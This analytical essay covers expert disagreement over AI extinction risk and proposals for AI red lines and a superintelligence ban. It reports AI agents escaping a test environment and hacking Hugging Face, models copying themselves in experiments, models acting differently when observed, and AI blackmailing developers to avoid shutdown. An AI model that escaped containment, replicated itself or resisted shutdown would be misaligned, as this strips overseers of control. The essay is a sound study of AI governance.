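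The worried group's main fear was losing control of AI. Its members thought alignment was hard and that competition would push companies to go ahead before solving it. They also thought a capable system would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament added that AI might improve itself, leaving people little time to notice and correct a mistake. The worried group pointed out that other species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them.

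Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this picture in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, because companies have to reorganize their work around it and learn where it is reliable. They argue that a system would have to perform well on less important jobs before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, and that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at those jobs. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and have argued elsewhere that estimates of its probability are too unreliable to guide policy.

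Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has different reasons for thinking extinction unlikely. He argues that language models learn mainly from text and so lack the understanding of the physical world that planning requires. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, but with new designs whose goals engineers can constrain. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also doubts that present methods will lead to general intelligence, because they remain unreliable in situations unlike their training data. Although he too considers extinction unlikely, he worries a great deal about misuse and has called for strict regulation.

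Doubts about present methods are mostly reasons to expect the danger later. If researchers find the missing methods, LeCun's low estimate of the risk will depend on his confidence that engineers can control the new systems, which more worried experts dispute.

Part of the gap may also come from expressing ignorance as a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a six-sided die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. You might say 1/6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and 4/6 if asked whether one could. Two people who agree completely about the die could therefore report 17% and 67%. Similarly, one expert may report only the danger that existing evidence supports, while another includes danger that the evidence doesn't rule out.

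None of this explains why months of discussion had so little effect. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on long-range questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. That may be right, but people can also keep disagreeing without bias if they start from different assumptions about how quickly the world changes. Almost nothing they can observe yet tests those assumptions.

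### What two opposing camps agreed on

The scenario "AI 2027", published in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes AI automating its own research and rapidly becoming superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views. Yet in November 2025, they and Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write "AI 2027", published a list of eleven points of agreement. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft.

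*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the next few years. Both camps thought AI systems might soon match or beat experts on most existing tests and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. High test scores therefore can't show which camp is right, because both thought them possible.

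Their shared policies, as published in Asterisk, include the following:

- Developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is.
- Current systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Companies should disclose their safety measures, let independent auditors test their models, and report in detail why they believe them safe. Whistleblowers need better protection.
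- Governments should build enough expertise to follow the technology, and should watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret.

The second of these is a prohibition, and it goes much further than the Lima statement. It is also a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept the same rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. "AI 2027" says a misaligned system might use such control to seize power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard human control as one of the main ways to keep AI manageable, and expect controlling AI to remain a human job in the long run.

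Those reasons could lead to different answers in some cases. "AI 2027" says in a footnote that it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI one day, if someone has rigorously shown that it is aligned or under adequate control. This exception comes from the more worried camp, which thinks extremely capable systems are on their way and that people may eventually have to trust them.

The two camps disagree about when to expect strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them and at lower cost. Both accept that such a system would not be a normal technology if it arrived within ten years. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it soon, and doubt that a laboratory could build it by scaling up language models, because such a system would have to learn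 from long experience in the real world.

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with "AI 2027" about whether automating AI research would cause an explosion in capabilities or run into other limits. They think other forms of control can provide much of the protection needed even if nobody solves alignment. "AI 2027" accepts this for weaker systems but predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

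No measure on the list would stop a company from building a more capable system. The measures they agreed on are useful even if the danger is small, but the value of limiting development depends on questions they did not settle.

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), at the American think tank RAND, looked for more general common ground. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, they argue that people need a way of living with AI that preserves meaningful human agency, and enough international stability to build it. Both camps could probably accept that, but they would still have to argue later about what it forbids, as with the balcony rule against "dangerous" use.

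### Whether the break-ins of 2026 moved anyone

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the technology firm Hugging Face for several days. Nobody intervened until Hugging Face raised the alarm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since reported other hacking incidents involving AI.

An opinion piece in Common Dreams, an American news site, collects statements that people at AI companies made in September. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees at AI developers are generally more concerned than junior ones.

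These statements show strong concern after the break-ins, but the break-ins may not have caused it. Hubinger had already spent years studying how AI systems might deceive their developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave clearer evidence of a change. He wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that safety work needed time to catch up, and he called for slower progress. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is more definite than most, but it describes damage far short of extinction.

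The 2023 forecasts suggest how much such an incident should matter to the sceptics. The median sceptic expected to move from 0.10% to 1% if evaluators found AI that could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The attack on Hugging Face partly resembles that, since the agents escaped their restrictions and worked together without permission, but attacking another company is different from surviving a shutdown attempt. Even a sceptic who treated the attack as equivalent to that finding would still be far below the worried group, whose median in that case was 25%.

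Narayanan and Kapoor can also fit the incident into their existing view. They had already agreed that AI would remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and they can see the break-in as a failure to isolate the agents properly. Those who worry about extinction can answer that isolation failed against agents much weaker than the ones they fear. LeCun and Marcus can also keep their doubts about general intelligence, because a system can be very good at hacking and poor at much else. But the break-ins make it harder to argue that AI must become generally intelligent before it can do serious harm on its own.

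### How long a ban would have to wait

Governments could try to identify the more reliable experts by their record. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's questions that now had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

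The experts did better on AI, but across all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. The institute has since set up a panel of experts that it surveys repeatedly about AI progress. The surveys may show whether experts come to agree on how fast AI will advance, but the 2022 participants still disagreed about extinction even when they assumed AGI would arrive on the same date.

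A ban that depends on experts agreeing about the chance of extinction is therefore unlikely to come soon. The participants expected the events they tested to close little of the gap by 2030. A dramatic surprise could narrow it more. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively. But by the time recursive self-improvement was clear enough to persuade them, governments might have little time left to negotiate. If it took a catastrophe to persuade everyone, the ban would come too late.

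However, governments may not need experts to agree on a probability. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought the policy response should be the same whether AI had a 1% or a 25% chance of killing 60% of humanity, since both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Others gave probabilities thousands of times lower and would probably need another reason to support a costly ban.

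## The Global Call for AI Red Lines, written to avoid a dispute about extinction

Campaigners who do not expect experts to agree on the chance of extinction can ask for prohibitions without mentioning it. In September 2025, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms".

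The signatories warn of engineered pandemics, disinformation, large-scale manipulation, threats to national security, mass unemployment and human rights violations. They add that it may become increasingly hard to exert "meaningful human control" over AI in the coming years, but the short text does not use the word "extinction".

More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed the call at its launch, and more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed by July 2026. The signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, 11 former heads of state and ministers, OpenAI's chief scientist and several prominent Chinese scientists. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write "AI 2027", and Gary Marcus, who considers extinction unlikely, both signed without having to give a probability of extinction.

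Signatories of the Global Call also did not have to choose any red lines. The organisers gave examples in a separate FAQ and wrote that the campaign does not focus on endorsing specific ones. The signatories agreed on a list of worries and left the rules to diplomats, so the Call differs from an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it.

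### The example prohibitions

The organisers began with eight examples of red lines and had ten by July 2026, after adding one on children and one on mass persuasion. They divide the examples into forbidden uses, which people may not make of AI, and forbidden behaviours, which AI systems must not be capable of. The last column of the table lists what an inspector would have to find out.

| Example | Organisers' category | What an inspector would have to establish |
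|---|---|---|
| Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons | Use | Who or what can order a launch |
| Killing with weapons that lack meaningful human control | Use | Whether a person really made the decision |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | What an authority does with its data |
| AI that poses as a human | Use | Whether users knew it was AI |
| Generating child sexual abuse material, or manipulating minors | Use | What the system produces and how it treats children |
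| Manipulating large populations with AI that out-persuades human experts | Use | How persuasive the system is, and what it was for |
| Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | What the agent could attack if someone let it |
| Systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | How much more a person can do with the system than without it |
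| Systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation | Behaviour | Whether they can, and what counts as authorisation |
| Systems that humans cannot shut down at once after losing control | Behaviour | Whether a shutdown would work in a situation that has not yet occurred |

The organisers' categories overlap. For example, they list mass persuasion as a use, but an inspector would have to measure how persuasive the system is. The more important difference is between acts that people can recognise and capabilities that somebody has to measure in advance. A nuclear launch is an obvious act, which helped the United States and China agree on their 2024 statement. Most of the behaviours in the table are capabilities, and tests for them can be wrong.

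The organisers also make past agreements sound firmer than they were. They say that all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a ban on mass surveillance, but the ban is part of a non-binding recommendation. They cite the UN's 2005 declaration on cloning as the source of a crucial global norm, although fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it.

### Why the word "extinction" is missing

In an online discussion after the launch, one of the organisers wrote that they had hesitated for a long time over whether to use the word "extinction". He said they left it out because most of the heads of state and organisations would otherwise have refused to sign, and they wanted the broadest and most influential coalition possible. He added that loss of meaningful human control comes before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, and that early conversations with signatories suggested policymakers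 find it more concrete.

The only evidence of how many people would have refused comes from the organisers, but their explanation is plausible. Someone who expects humanity to survive can still object to losing control over power grids or armies, so people with very different forecasts can accept the phrase.

The Call does not remove the disagreement about timing, though. The sceptics in the 2023 project expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future, but centuries later than the worried participants did. A government that shares the sceptics' view has little reason to accept a burdensome rule by the end of 2026, however the campaigners describe the danger.

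Some readers thought the organisers had given up too much. One asked whether superintelligence itself should be the most important red line. One of the organisers answered that a ban on self-improvement would cover the systems that come before superintelligence. A month later, a separate statement proposed prohibiting superintelligence.

### The scientists' statement from Beijing

An earlier group had not avoided the subject. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. Their statement from a meeting in Beijing, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". It proposes that no AI system should:

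- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines while naming the danger openly, but they were a small group who mostly shared the concern and had no voters or ministries to answer to. All five lines concern what AI systems do. None covers surveillance, on which participants from China and the West might have found it harder to agree.

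The proposed red lines also put the burden of proof on developers, as strong versions of the precautionary principle do. Sceptics then can't delay action by questioning the evidence of danger, because a system stays off the market until its developer shows that it is safe. This makes disagreement about risk matter less only if the parties agree on what counts as proof. The scientists suggested rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Companies already test their models, but nobody can prove mathematically that a large language model will never copy itself, so a regulator who required such a proof would in effect ban these models.

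### The complaint that the examples are generic

A critic of the Global Call who cares about the same dangers argued in the same online debate that a red line needs a clear threshold, so that everyone can see when somebody has crossed it, and that almost none of the examples had one. He pointed out that governments already use AI for surveillance, and that AI arguably already gives some help with weapons of mass destruction. He then wrote three red lines in the same style, against AI that threatens many jobs, communicates anything inaccurate or takes water from places short of it. He thought all three would be terrible policies, but could not see what in the organisers' approach would exclude them. He feared that people were signing up to very different things and would quarrel later.

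The organiser replied that the call was a first step and choosing the lines would come next. A technical body could set the thresholds and update them. He compared this with nuclear power and aviation, where regulators accept an arbitrary but useful limit, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year.

Engineers can estimate the failure rates of aircraft from decades of flights and tests of individual parts, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, which weakens the comparison. The organiser also suggested some stricter lines, including a ban on any system that an international panel of experts judged to have a non-trivial probability of killing everyone. That would revive the dispute the call was written to avoid, because experts' estimates differ so widely that the panel's judgment would depend largely on who appointed its members.

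The critic seems right that most of the examples are not yet rules. He is less convincing about the red line on nuclear weapons, which describes a recognisable act.

### Agreement between people who fear different harms

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, had proposed a similar coalition four years earlier. They were concerned about a split between researchers who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those who worry about much more capable future AI. Policymakers who see the two camps quarrelling may treat them as competing interest groups and listen to neither. Stix and Maas argued that the camps should make incompletely theorized agreements wherever a shared problem is urgent and their theoretical dispute has no prospect of ending soon.

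They suggested that both camps could support limits on publishing research that is easy to misuse, one because criminals might exploit vulnerable people and the other because of what the open development of advanced AI could lead to. Both could also support limits on military AI and rules against AI-driven disinformation and opaque manipulation.

They concede three weaknesses:

- The agreement may be brittle, like the balcony rule, because a new question can split the parties.
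- It is a stopgap. By agreeing early on one policy, the camps might cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer another.
- The parties may settle on vague principles, such as that developers should act responsibly. Stix and Maas call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because people stop debating their differences and get no usable policy in return.

To solve the last problem, they propose agreeing on something as specific as a certification scheme with named tests. The Global Call is still vague by that standard, although its organisers acknowledge that the specific rules have yet to come.

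In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) build on this proposal with a common standard for present and future systems. A negative right protects a person from interference, as the right not to be tortured does, while a positive right entitles them to something, such as schooling. Bajgar and Horenovsky would require every civilian AI system to respect a list of negative rights, starting with those that nearly all countries already protect, such as the rights to life and property. Governments would not have to agree on where the rights come from. They expect even authoritarian governments to accept such a requirement, since none wants dangerous machines violating people's rights in its streets.

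Charters of rights are also vague, so Bajgar and Horenovsky would refer hard cases to a court. Under their definition, an AI system's behaviour respects human rights if a designated system of adjudication would judge that it does. Developers would train their systems to predict these judgments and reject any plan that a court would rule against.

This gives the parties a way to settle what counts as a harm, which is mainly a dispute about values. It helps much less with a dispute about risk. Almost any action carries some small chance of killing someone, so Bajgar and Horenovsky let the system weigh a large but finite penalty against the probability of a violation. Someone must still estimate that probability, and no court could correct the estimate after an extinction. The consensus might also be narrower than they hope, because a government that wants to keep rogue machines off its streets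 may still want to use machines it controls to track its critics.

### Testing the line on self-replication

The ban on self-replication appears in both the Beijing statement and the Global Call, which makes it a good test of whether an agreed phrase can become a rule. Applying the ban requires a definition of "replicating".

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two freely available language models had already crossed this line. With software that let them run commands on a computer, Meta's model produced a working, separate copy of itself in 50% of trials and Alibaba's did so in 90%. When a reader raised this result in the online discussion, the Global Call's organiser answered that such systems could not yet replicate at full scale on the internet.

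They were describing the same evidence. If a system crosses the line by copying its files to a computer it can access, the ban covers models that anyone could already download. If it crosses the line only by surviving on the internet while people try to delete it, testers must also measure whether it can obtain its own files, pay for or break into other computers, and hide.

The word "authorisation" is also hard to define. Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to start as many copies of itself as a job needs, and it starts 5,000. She authorised the copies in a sense, but she probably did not expect or check them.

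The ban on self-improvement is harder still, because improvement is gradual. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines at a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference. According to The Future Society's summary, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, some pointed out that companies already use AI to train and improve other AI, so any limit would be arbitrary and people would contest it.

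OpenAI's safety framework treats self-improvement as critical if, for several months, AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. This threshold is measurable, but mainly by OpenAI, which would confirm that it had been crossed only after months of very fast progress.

Some participants in London preferred to ban AI systems from updating their own internal parameters while in use. An inspector could check this more easily than "significant improvement", but the rule may not match the danger people had in mind. It would cover a harmless spam filter that learns from each message, and it would miss an AI system that writes most of the code for its successor.

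### Who decides that the line has been crossed

Developers know their systems best but lose money if those systems fail a safety test. The organisers of the Global Call suggest an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Participants in London discussed licensing independent companies to test models against safety limits that governments set.

A model can also mislead an honest tester. The participants noted that some advanced models already behave differently when they detect observation, so a model that fails to copy itself in a test may be unable to do so or may be hiding the ability. The Beijing scientists' red line on deception was meant to address this problem, but checking whether a model has crossed it requires the same kind of test.

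Even a perfect test would not settle where to put the limit. Suppose it measures the chance that a model will escape and copy itself after release. A catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and keeping the model off the market costs 6 and removes the danger. One party thinks an escaped model would cause a catastrophe 30% of the time, and the other thinks 1%. (These numbers are invented.)

| What happens when a model crosses the line | Cost | Limit the worried party wants | Limit the sceptical party wants |
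|---|---|---|---|
| The company may not release it | 6 | 2% chance of escape | 60% chance of escape |
| The company must isolate it better | 0.1 | 0.03% | 1% |

If a test that both parties trust shows that a model has a 20% chance of escaping, the worried party will say that it has crossed the line and the sceptical party will say that it has not. Although they signed the same sentence, they disagree about risk and so choose different probabilities as the limit.

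The second row shows a case where the parties can agree. If crossing the line only obliges the company to take a cheap precaution, assumed for simplicity to remove the danger, both parties want to act on the same model. Governments could therefore attach inexpensive duties, such as outside testing and better isolation, to a low limit and postpone the argument about when to halt a release. They would still have that argument if a model kept failing after these measures.

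### What the London experts thought enforceable

Many participants in London warned that red lines could become "purely symbolic" unless someone can verify them technically. There was strong support for requiring independent tests before a company releases a model.

Participants expected governments to look for exceptions. A government that believes it is racing a rival may cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight is enough. Participants thought any universal red line on loss of control would first require coordination between the United States and China, which would be difficult to secure. Rules based on the amount of computing power used in training may also stop working as developers learn to achieve the same capabilities with less computing power.

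Participants were more hopeful about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because treaties already prohibit or restrict these. Several wanted courts to apply the existing treaties to AI, since a new agreement might be weaker. This fits the threshold model, because most governments have already given up chemical and biological weapons and would lose little by prohibiting the use of AI to help make them.

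Less than three months after the launch of the Global Call, participants at a meeting organised by one of the groups behind it were cautious about its main demand. They broadly agreed that governments should add red lines step by step to procurement rules, model laws and the regulation of particular industries, rather than wait for an ambitious treaty.

They also suggested holding AI companies to the limits in their own safety frameworks. This would avoid much of the argument over thresholds, because each company has already chosen its own. But the companies' limits differ, and a company can rewrite its framework when a limit becomes inconvenient.

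### The binding prohibitions in the EU AI Act

The European Union has shown that governments can agree on binding prohibitions for AI. Article 5 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, originally listed eight forbidden practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty with similar results;
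- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated or disproportionate ways;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce their race, religion, politics or sexual orientation;
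- identifying people by face or other biometrics in public in real time for law enforcement, except in certain serious cases.

These rules have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Every item describes something a person or organisation does with AI, often in a named setting. To check whether an employer installed software to read its workers' emotions, a regulator doesn't have to forecast what the software might do next year. Some wording is still open to dispute. The London participants doubted that anyone could easily define "material" manipulation or prove that an AI system caused a particular psychological harm, and regulators will face both problems under the first item. But the EU has regulators and courts to settle such disputes, so its members could adopt the wording before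 they knew exactly what it covered.

The EU also had advantages that the UN lacks. No single member state could veto the law. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which removed some of the hardest conflicts of interest. And people mostly object to these practices because they violate privacy, equality or freedom, so a member state could support the ban without believing that a catastrophe was likely.

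None of the eight practices prohibited by Article 5 of the EU AI Act concerns self-replication or loss of control. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not forbid any particular capability. European governments accepted bans on recognisable practices and chose risk management for the dangers that are hardest to measure. Article 5 is therefore good evidence that governments can agree on some AI prohibitions, but weak evidence that they could agree to prohibit the last four examples in the Global Call.

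### What governments had done by December 2026

The organisers had suggested a timetable. Governments could endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 and define them further at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, the General Assembly could invite negotiations, or a group of willing states could begin them.

The organisers report that over the following months they spoke to diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries. They say the same six areas of concern, including loss of control, cyberattacks and the safety of children, came up independently in every workshop. Participants had probably seen the campaign's published list, which may explain some of the agreement. The organisers do not report that governments endorsed any red lines in Delhi.

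On 7 September 2026, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights made a similar demand in a speech to the Human Rights Council (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). He shared "the concerns of industry insiders" that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, and called on countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines with independent verification. These countries would be a much smaller group than the whole UN. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reported that several countries were competing to shape global rules as their own AI initiatives reached the Council.

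Türk used the kind of language that the Global Call's organisers had avoided a year earlier. That summer's reports of AI agents getting out of control, which Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) mentions alongside his speech, may have made such language easier to use. But he does not need to win over a parliament or a defence ministry, so his speech does not show that governments would now accept it.

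Türk also described AI as "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Looking for these events avoids some of the problems of measuring a capability, but people can recognise them only after they have happened. Türk did not say what should then happen to the system. A company could reply that it needs a more secure testing environment rather than a less powerful model.

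A week later, according to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*, he asked companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement until researchers have made it safe. He wanted governments to require independent testing and the reporting of serious incidents. He called industry cooperation an urgent first step but "nowhere near sufficient".

On the day of the first speech, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that the deadline was four months away and that no such agreement existed. The main steps of November concerned two of the ten examples, both of which governments had been discussing for years. The parties in Geneva gave themselves until 2028 to work on autonomous weapons, and Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to keep humans involved in major military actions. Neither step created an enforceable prohibition, and governments entered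 December without the agreement the Global Call had asked for. The Global Dialogue, which the organisers had hoped would define the red lines, next meets in May 2027.

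## The proposed prohibition of superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, a month after the launch of the Global Call, another group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and until the public strongly supported developing superintelligence.

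The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety, which organised an earlier letter about extinction, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center wrote about it.

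The statement's preamble mentions extinction, which the Global Call avoided, but also economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security. A signatory needs to accept only one of these reasons to support the ban. Because the signatories agreed on a rule, and not just on a list of worries, the statement is closer to an incompletely theorized agreement than the Global Call is. It does not explain how anyone would enforce the ban.

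### Who has to win the argument

Governments usually restrict a technology after somebody persuades them that it is dangerous. Under the statement, supporters of superintelligence would instead have to persuade scientists that it is safe, and the ban would stay as long as experts disagreed. This is a strong version of the precautionary principle applied to a single technology. The forecasters of 2022 and 2023 changed their views little after months of discussion, so a broad consensus could take decades or never come.

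The statement does not define "broad". If nine experts in ten had to agree, a worried minority of 15% could keep the ban in force indefinitely. Russia has used a similar rule, the consensus requirement in Geneva, to block a ban on autonomous weapons.

Governments would still have to adopt the ban first, and its supporters would have to persuade them. A government that thinks the danger is remote can refuse to sign. It also has an additional reason to refuse, because a ban that only a consensus can lift may be permanent. Reversing the burden of proof therefore makes the ban harder to lift and probably harder to adopt.

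The condition about public support does not depend on risk. Even if every scientist considered a superintelligence safe, people could reject it because they did not want machines to replace them. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. But those answers concern speed, and many of the 67% might still oppose a ban.

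### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, propose a treaty led by the United States and China to ban superintelligence. They believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time and that a halt, possibly for decades, is the only acceptable response. But they note that people who worry only about unemployment, war or misuse could also support the treaty.

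Nobody can reliably predict what an AI system will be able to do before it is trained, so the treaty limits the computing used in training. This computing is measured in arithmetic operations, and training a large model takes more than 10²⁴ (a million billion billion) of them.

| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
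| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in a monitored facility |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had passed the top limit. People could keep using these models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

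A limit on computing would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to build equally capable AI with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. Eventually an ordinary home computer might be dangerous. They would therefore also forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative.

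Governments would have 120 days to find and register their chip clusters and move them into monitored facilities. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show what the chips were doing. Satellites can spot the largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a small city, and sales records would help find smaller ones.

Research is harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, so governments could interview many of them and offer asylum to whistleblowers. But they admit a few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

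The United States and China would initially form the treaty's executive council, which would act only by consensus. The council would have to approve any inspection of a suspicious site, so as drafted, either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. Both would also rely on their own intelligence agencies, which would reduce this problem but not solve it.

A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues describe force as a last resort and compare it to the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Members could also take these actions against countries that had never joined. Attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, and that country might not believe that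 the attacker's only motive was to prevent superintelligence.

The treaty could come in six stages. The first would be a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, building on their 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. The second would add secure lines of communication and advance notice of large training runs. In the third, the two countries would negotiate limits and test inspection methods, and in the fourth, the treaty would take effect. The last two stages would be for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence. The incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, though neither government has presented it as a step towards a ban.

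Scher and colleagues admit their plan has serious drawbacks. The world would lose some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might reveal secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They also say the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

### How the ban would end

A government asked to sign will want to know how long it would be bound. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined comparable agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their provisions for ending obligations mostly covered how a dissatisfied country could leave.

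One option is to give the ban a fixed time limit. Anyone can tell when it has expired, but companies would spend the last months preparing to race ahead and lobbying against renewal. Another option is to relax the ban after a period without serious AI incidents. But safe years under a ban are weak evidence of what would happen without one, and somebody who wanted to keep the ban could cause an incident on purpose.

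Governments could instead ask a council of experts to judge whether the danger had fallen enough. Finke points out that governments might disagree with the council they had appointed. They may weigh the dangers differently, for example if one government worries about mass unemployment and the council mainly about AI escaping control. They may also be more or less cautious than the council. A government that foresees such disagreement may refuse to sign because it wants to make the decision itself.

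Finke recommends a five-year ban. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and the governments would decide whether to accept them. If the governments could not agree, they could extend the ban by two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, and members might need to respond to an outsider that was catching up.

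| Proposal | What ends the ban | If the parties continue to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and public support | The ban continues |
| Scher and colleagues | Agreement between all members of the executive council | The ban continues, unless a country withdraws with 12 months' notice and gives up its large chip clusters |
| Finke | Agreed conditions, or the end of the fixed period | The ban ends unless the parties agree to extend it |

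Finke's version should be easier for a sceptical government to sign because it limits in advance what that government would give up, but the worried side would get less from it. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

Finke assumes that the signatories already consider AI about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. This assumption leaves out the governments that would be hardest to persuade. Finke also expects beliefs about the risk to converge as the dangers become clearer, but the forecasting studies suggest that this may take a long time.

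### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this approach in "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it, because there are no comparable past cases and no tested theory to calculate it from. They therefore think governments should not justify a burdensome restriction by multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss. Instead, governments should look for measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions about AI are wrong.

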